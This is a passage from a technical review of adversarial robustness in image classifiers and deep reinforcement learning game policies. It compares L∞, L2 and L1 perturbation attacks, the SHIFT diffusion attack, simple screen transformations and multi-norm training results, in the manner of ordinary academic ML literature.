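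The gradient's change of direction probably explains more than its size. L2 PGD rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, so a small gradient doesn't shorten the step. But the change of direction may partly reflect steps that were too long for these classifiers.

Whatever the cause, the L2 attack failed to find more damaging perturbations that its limit allowed, and this happened at smaller limits too. Each L2 limit in the table allows every perturbation that the L∞ limit beside it allows, so a perfect L2 attack would leave accuracy no higher than the L∞ attack did.

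| L∞ limit | Accuracy under L∞ | L2 limit that contains it | Accuracy under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

At an L2 limit of 3.5, the classifier's true accuracy is at most 4.2%, not 65.5%. It is also at most 4.2% at a limit of 7.0, even though the L2 attack left accuracy at 56%.

Attacks that did not use the classifier's own gradient confirmed this. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained classifier cut the accuracy of the classifier trained by reinforcement learning to 8.3%. Square Attack, which changes random square regions and uses no gradient, cut the accuracy of both kinds of classifier to about 12%. Checking for this kind of failure with a transferred attack takes little compute, and researchers could do the same for a policy.

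The study also trained ordinary classifiers on FGSM examples with an L∞ limit of 3/255. This raised accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255 from 13% to 25%, but accuracy under the L2 attack, which had a limit of 7.0, stayed at 5%. That limit was four times the matched one, so the L2 test was severe.

### False images that look real

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that recent defences succeed because the attacks used against them are weak. They say norm-bounded perturbations rarely change what an image means. For example, if noise is added to a driving policy's image of a pedestrian, the image still shows a pedestrian.

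The SHIFT attack uses an image generator trained on normal play to produce a realistic next frame, and steers it towards frames that make the policy choose a bad action. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, and might remove a pedestrian from the scene. SHIFT-I works from the false frames it has already shown, so the policy sees an imaginary but consistent course of events.

One study compared attacks on a policy for Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The policy uses DP-DQN, a defence that tries to remove perturbations with its own image generator. An undefended policy scores 34.1 when nobody attacks it.

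| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, L∞ limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Raising the L∞ limit from 1/255 to 15/255 barely changed the score. SHIFT-O changed fewer actions than the rotation but lowered the score more, presumably because it targeted actions with low Q-values.

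L∞ training gave mixed protection against SHIFT. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored 19.4 points under SHIFT-O, while an ordinary DQN scored 1.2. In Pong, both lost 21–0, although SA-DQN had won 21–0 under PGD attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

All of Sun and colleagues' norm-bounded attacks used L∞, so their results don't support a conclusion about every norm. An L1 attack can change what a screen means, as the fake ball in Pong showed. An L∞ limit of 15/255 matches an L1 limit of 1,660, which is enough to repaint a patch of about 20 × 20 pixels in each of four frames. That is more than enough to add or erase cars in Freeway. DP-DQN might still recognize and remove a crudely painted car, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

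An L2 limit might also allow such images. Sun and colleagues report that their generator's frames were closer to the true frames in L2 distance than PGD's were, even when PGD had a small budget. If this also holds for the frames that mislead the policy, the L2 limit already allows damaging images that look real, and the usual attacks fail to find them.

### Rotation, blurring and brightness

An attacker may not need to optimize the perturbation. Korkmaz altered every screen of a game in the same simple way, without using any information about the policy. The table shows results for BankHeist as a share of the gap between the policy's normal score and the lowest possible score. SA-DDQN is a version of SA-DQN.

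| Change to the screen | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Median blurring | 98% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly every change ruined all three policies, so L∞ training offered little protection. Blurring was an exception, but only for SA-DDQN. A small rotation or shift moves the edges of objects, which can change pixels there by far more than a limit of 1/255 allows, even when the picture looks much the same.

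These settings were too strong to show which policy was the most fragile, so Korkmaz also varied their strength. Over a wide range, the policies trained to resist attack failed before the ordinary ones. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made a robustly trained policy collapse but barely affected an ordinary one.

If those figures are 8-bit brightness levels, the brightness change is an L∞ perturbation of about 3/255 to 20/255. The robustly trained policy would therefore have failed under the norm it was trained to resist, at a size not far beyond its usual limit of 1/255. The ordinary policy withstood this change, although PGD defeats such policies at 1/255. Korkmaz suggests that training against fine-grained noise can leave a policy more vulnerable to changes in the broad pattern of light and dark.

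*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) looked for the direction in which a policy is most sensitive across many screens. Robustly trained policies still had such directions, but they differed from those of ordinary policies and varied much more over time. Perturbations from an ordinary policy may therefore transfer less well to a robust one, but the robust policy still has weaknesses.

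### Training against several norms

Training against several kinds of attack at once does not always solve this problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some classification tasks, no classifier can resist them all. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label. The attacker has an L∞ limit of 0.04 or an L1 limit of 2.

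- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from the L∞ attack, which moves the feature by just 0.04. The L1 attack can move it all the way from +1 to −1.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a typical total of 200 when the label is +1, and is right about 98% of the time. The L1 attack can change that total by only 2. The L∞ attack can change it by 400, which turns 200 into −200.

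Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier is wrong at least half the time when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer. The L1 limit of 2 is far below the matched limit of 400, at which a classifier that resisted every L1 attack would also resist every L∞ attack.

Resisting several kinds of attack at once is easier with real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers either on all the attacks or on whichever attack was strongest for each picture. These classifiers usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than classifiers trained for a single attack. The result was much worse on handwritten digits, where the apparent resistance to L1 and L2 attacks was not real. They also warn that combining two classifiers, each robust to one norm, may produce a system that is robust to neither.

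None of the policy defences described here trains against more than one norm. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described a single norm as the most common choice. SA-DQN could in principle use a set B(s) that combines L∞, L2 and L1 limits, searching separately under each norm for the worst screen.

Another option is to detect attacks instead of resisting them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set their detector's threshold using only normal play, so it needs no examples of attacks under any norm. But their supporting proof assumes that the attacker's penalty on perturbation size curves only gently, as a squared L2 length does. The proof doesn't cover an L1 penalty, which has a sharp kink at zero.

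For Pong, the full matched L1 budget may be too large for any policy to learn to resist. Erasing the ball and drawing it elsewhere in all four frames changes about 16 values, well within the budget of 28.2 at ε = 0.001. Little in the policy's input then shows where the real ball is, apart from clues such as the opponent's movements. A policy with a longer memory might notice the ball jump, but an attacker could move the false ball gradually, much as SHIFT-I builds a consistent false history. Training against such an attacker would teach the policy to ignore the ball. Drawing one false ball at full contrast in all four frames has an L1 norm of about 8, so a limit below that would be a more reasonable target.
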